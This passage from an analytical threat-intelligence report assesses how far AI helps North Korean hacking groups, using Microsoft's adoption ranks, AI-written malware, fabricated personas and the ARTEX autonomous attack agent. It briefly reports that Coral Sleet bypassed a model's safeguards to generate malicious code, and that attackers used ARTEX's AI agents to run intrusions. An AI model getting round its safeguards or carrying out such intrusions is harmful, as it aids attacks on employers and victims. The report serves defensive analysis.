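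All these measures are least effective when an American poses as the employee, appears on camera and keeps the laptop at home, because both the face and the location are genuine. This arrangement involves very little AI. To detect it, the employer has to notice the remote-control device, or that the person on the calls can't explain the work.

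## How Microsoft rates the gain from AI

Microsoft has given its opinion several times since 2024 on how much AI helps North Korean groups, which matters when deciding how seriously to take them. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), a study Microsoft published with OpenAI, treated language models as one more productivity tool for attackers. Microsoft's later assessments put more weight on speed and scale.

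| Date | Whom the verdict covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Five groups from four countries | A productivity tool; no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks |
| June 2025 | North Korea's remote IT workers | AI improves the scale and sophistication of their operations |
| March 2026 | Attackers in general, with Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet as the main examples | A "force multiplier"; people keep control, and nobody yet uses AI agents on a large scale |
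| October 2026 | Eight North Korean groups | High adoption overall; people still direct the operations |
| November 2026 | Users of ARTEX, an AI hacking agent, including two North Korean groups | No new techniques, but existing ones at machine speed |

The rows cover different groups, so the table records Microsoft's opinions, not a series of measurements. The company's view of novelty has hardly changed in almost three years, and it has kept saying that people are in charge. After the RSAC 2026 security conference, Microsoft (2026) wrote that attackers' objectives had not changed and that there was typically still a "human-in-the-loop". But its view of how fast the groups work and how much they can do at once has changed.

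Microsoft attaches no number to the phrase "force multiplier". In presenting its 2026 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) used the phrase again to describe one of the three most significant threats it expected over the next year. The other two were attacks through open-source software and attacks on edge devices, such as the routers that connect a network to the internet. These judgements are about attackers worldwide and don't measure how much any North Korean group has gained.

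### The scale of October 2026

The October report replaced a single verdict with a rank for each group. From the bottom, the four stages are emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. As IntelFusions explains them, a group at the emerging stage is experimenting, while an operationalized group uses AI across its whole workflow. The names of the middle stages suggest a group that is finding more uses for AI and then one that is working faster because of it. Microsoft placed the groups as follows:

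- **Operationalized:** Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet, Jasper Sleet
- **Accelerating:** Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet
- **Expanding:** Emerald Sleet
- **Emerging:** none

This ranking puts groups in order but does not measure how far apart they are. IntelFusions does not indicate what share of a group's tasks must involve AI before it moves up, or whether the step from expanding to accelerating is as large as the next one.

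Each rank also covers a whole group, which suits some groups better than others. On Microsoft's podcast in March 2026, the analyst Greg Schlomer said that Jasper Sleet had thousands of operators in a very decentralised organisation, and that different cells might use quite different tools. Some cells may therefore use AI for nearly everything and others for very little. "Operationalized" is probably a fair description of what the programme as a whole can do but a poor guide to how much any one worker uses AI.

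Microsoft ranks Emerald Sleet lowest of the eight, but that may be too low, given the local AI tools that Genians found on Kimsuky's servers. Schlomer said the group had used much the same methods for nearly a decade. A group whose methods already work has less reason to rebuild them around AI, though it could still gain a good deal from better emails alone.

### What the top ranks rest on

In 2024 OpenAI had Emerald Sleet's actual requests. Much of the evidence reported from October 2026 is less direct, because Microsoft inferred that a group used AI from how fast it worked or how its files and code looked.

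Coral Sleet's use of AI is the best documented. In March 2026 Microsoft published fragments of the group's OtterCookie malware that contained green check marks for successful requests, red crosses for errors, and conversational comments such as "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Language models often write code this way, and people who write malware by hand have little reason to. The marks are good evidence that a model wrote those fragments, but they don't show that using a model made the malware work better.

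Microsoft also reported that Coral Sleet used AI agents to prepare its lures from start to finish, including fake company websites and the servers behind them, and that it bypassed a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. The workflow that Microsoft linked to an AI development platform has been running since April 2026, according to IntelFusions, and plants malicious code in private GitHub repositories.

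A second analyst on the podcast, introduced as Vlad H., had tracked Coral Sleet for about three years. For most of that time its abilities, targets and methods were fairly consistent, but in the last six months or less it had sped up sharply. It was trying new kinds of attack, dropping those that failed and expanding those that worked. He attributed this to the group's use of AI at every step. His account is more persuasive than an observation from a single point in time because he watched the same group throughout. But more staff or a new manager could also speed a group up, and he gave no count of victims or of money stolen.

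The analysts went further in conversation than Microsoft did in writing. Asked whether attackers were already using malware written entirely by AI, Vlad H. answered "One hundred percent". In its report, published the same month, Microsoft wrote that AI typically sped up work that human operators still guided, and that end-to-end authorship remained with those operators. Both can be true if a model writes all the code while a person decides what the program should do, but the two statements give very different impressions of how much the operators still contribute.

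The reported evidence that Jade Sleet, which IntelFusions calls TraderTraitor, uses generative AI is mostly the speed of its activity. Between 8 and 12 June 2026, the group impersonated an AI-powered blockchain intelligence company to approach people in cybersecurity, AI, blockchain and recruitment. It then did the same with two more front companies. IntelFusions puts all three in one week at the top of its article, but gives those dates only for the first. For each company, the group had separate web domains, social media profiles and industry knowledge. Microsoft concluded from the speed and breadth of this activity that the group was using generative AI to learn about its targets and reach more of them.

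The inference is reasonable, because a chatbot can quickly write convincing material for three companies, but it is weaker than the evidence on Coral Sleet's code. A team that had prepared the companies over several months could also launch them within days of each other, and the result would look the same from outside. IntelFusions mentions no file or account that ties Jade Sleet to a particular AI tool, so the evidence for the highest rank on the scale is weak.

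Jade Sleet's rank is also surprising because in March Schlomer had named it as one of the more bureaucratic groups that probably lacked the freedom to "start playing with AI immediately". Three months later it ran the front companies, and by October it was at the top. Either it changed very quickly or he had underestimated it. He did say that the research was at an early stage and that he expected to see a clear difference in six months compared with two years earlier.

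His team was by then "really proactive in looking for" signs of AI, and researchers who look harder find more signs even when the groups they watch have not changed. That effort probably explains some of the rise from the 2024 verdict to the 2026 ranks, but it would not explain code full of emojis or dozens of documents created within minutes.

### The accelerating groups

Onyx Sleet used more than 100 PDF lures in high-volume phishing against people in South Korea. Microsoft says it is concerned that a group able to regenerate its lures quickly is harder to block, since a filter that recognises one document may miss the next. This gain is plausible, and a defender could measure it by comparing how many lures got past the same filter before and after the group began using AI. IntelFusions does not report this comparison or how many recipients opened the files.

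In the August 2026 attack on Rust software, Sapphire Sleet's malware compiled some of its code while running, most likely to avoid detection. Microsoft considered this a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools and thought AI had "likely" helped. A group can also improve by hiring a better programmer, so the improvement alone is weak evidence of AI.

IntelFusions' examples for Diamond Sleet are weaker still. The group built fake telecoms companies with tailored personas, which AI makes easier. It also returned to oil and gas targets for the first time since 2023, which has no obvious connection with AI. Microsoft also named Cursor, a commercial code editor with a built-in AI assistant, among the tools that had likely helped several of the groups write, debug and disguise code. Millions of honest programmers use similar tools, so banning such tools is not a realistic defence.

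This sort of evidence may become harder to use as AI writes more of the code. Vlad H. recalled a colleague who could recognise a malware author from the way a program's opening lines were arranged. A model can rewrite the same program in a new style several times a week, so that the style no longer identifies the author. Emojis and chatty comments may show that a model wrote a program, but not who asked for it. Microsoft can rank a group only if it can tell which attacks that group carried out.

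### ARTEX

Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. ARTEX is a free, open-source program that automates this work. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out with little further human input. A developer released ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

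Microsoft had seen Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet using ARTEX only since late October, days before it published the ranks on the 29th. It took their quick uptake as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear. The dates only partly support this. The FBI says others were using ARTEX maliciously by August, which would put the North Korean groups about two months behind the earliest abusers, unless they had started before Microsoft noticed.

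A month later, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) again named both groups, alongside Chinese ones such as Salt Typhoon. It described the groups as speeding up work they already did: surveying networks, attacking passwords and other credentials, and exploiting web applications. In *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*, Greig (2026) quotes the company as saying that the tool "does not introduce new attack techniques" but can get from first survey to lasting, privileged access "in a matter of minutes".

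The FBI's figure is slower than Microsoft's: some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The two figures don't conflict, because Microsoft was describing what the tool can do and the FBI was describing what had happened. Neither figure comes with the time the same attackers would have needed without ARTEX, which is necessary for estimating uplift.

ARTEX's speed makes it easier to detect. By default it does nothing to hide its activity, and Microsoft says the most reliable sign of it is a wide variety of requests in a very short time. The FBI also calls the traffic noisy, but warns that an attack may reach its objective before defenders can coordinate a response. The noise could outweigh the benefit of speed for a group that wants to stay in a network unnoticed for months, but it matters much less to one that wants to take something and leave.

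The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex intrusions. That would help newcomers most. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are experienced state groups, so they have more to gain from speed. The FBI describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, but its summary doesn't attribute them to any country, so they aren't evidence of what North Korean groups have achieved with the tool.

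ARTEX has no language model of its own and connects to another provider's. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models. An American provider searching its own accounts, as OpenAI did in 2024, would not find attacks that used those models, but the burst of traffic would still be visible at the victim's end.

Microsoft places both North Korean users of ARTEX at the accelerating stage, below Jasper Sleet. Much of Jasper Sleet's reported AI use consists of writing résumés, interview answers and messages to colleagues. The order makes sense if the scale measures adoption, because Jasper Sleet uses AI in more parts of its work, but it would be hard to defend as a ranking of danger or technical power.

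### High adoption with little uplift

Some invented numbers show how far adoption and uplift can come apart. A team of IT workers earns:

applications × share that lead to an interview × share of interviews that lead to a job × months in the job × monthly pay

Suppose that without AI the team sends 1,000 applications, gets interviews from 2 percent of them and is hired after 10 percent of the interviews. That makes 20 interviews and 2 jobs. If each job lasts six months and pays $8,000 a month, the team earns $96,000. The table shows three possible outcomes if the team then adopts AI for every task.

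| Invented case | Applications | Job offers | Jobs filled | Months in each job | Earnings | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 6 | $96,000 | – |
| AI doubles applications and lengthens jobs | 2,000 | 4 | 4 | 9 | $288,000 | $192,000 |
| The same, but the laptop farm has room for three workers | 2,000 | 4 | 3 | 9 | $216,000 | $120,000 |
| AI doubles applications, but wary employers interview only 1 percent | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 6 | $96,000 | $0 |

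The team uses AI throughout its work in all three AI cases, so it would belong at the top of Microsoft's scale. Its uplift ranges from nothing to twice its original income.

Schlomer said on the podcast that the time needed to build believable personas used to limit the IT workers, and that AI had removed this limit completely. After that, he said, the limit was how many hours a day a worker had for applying. He may well be right about personas, but the laptop farm becomes the next bottleneck, because a chatbot can't replace the facilitator who runs it. The team could ease that bottleneck by recruiting another facilitator, who would want a share of the money.

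The last row is plausible because uplift also depends on what other applicants do. When honest applicants also use chatbots, employers receive more applications that all match the advert, and they may respond by interviewing a smaller share or by insisting on a meeting in person. A team that adopted AI would then only keep its place, so comparing its income before and after would show no gain, even though it would earn less without AI.

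Microsoft does not appear to have published these rates for North Korean workers, with or without AI. The team that Nisos infiltrated used ChatGPT and received roughly one offer for every 2,200 applications, far worse than the one in 500 assumed here. Nobody knows how the same people would have done without ChatGPT.

### Skilled workers or dependent ones

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of the IT workers depended on its Claude models for basic tasks, including simple programming and professional communication in English. Microsoft, by contrast, had described the workers two months earlier as skilled people whom some employers counted among their most talented staff.

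Uplift depends heavily on this difference. In the invented example, a worker earns $48,000 from six months in a job. If the worker could not have held the job without a chatbot, the chatbot accounts for all of that money. A skilled worker who uses it to finish an hour earlier each day gains no extra income from it, unless the spare hours go into a second job.

There are thousands of these workers, so both companies can be right about some of them. Anthropic sees workers through what they ask Claude, so its evidence overrepresents those who need the most help. Basic questions are also imperfect evidence of inability, because experienced programmers routinely give simple tasks to a model to save time. Microsoft's evidence may instead overstate workers' ability, because Claude or an undisclosed colleague may have done the work that employers praised.

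Microsoft's description seems to fit the earlier workers, since the scheme was already large before ChatGPT existed and many of them must have been able to do the job unaided or with human help. Anthropic's finding is more likely to hold for people who joined later. If chatbots let North Korea send workers it would once have had to train for years, the programme can grow faster, which would help it more than any improvement in résumés.

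Microsoft's view has since moved closer to Anthropic's. In March 2026 it wrote that AI helps the workers meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains", and Schlomer expected AI tools to narrow the gap between North Korea's weaker and stronger hacking groups. If he is right, the weakest groups and workers have the most to gain, and a scale that measures adoption would not identify them.
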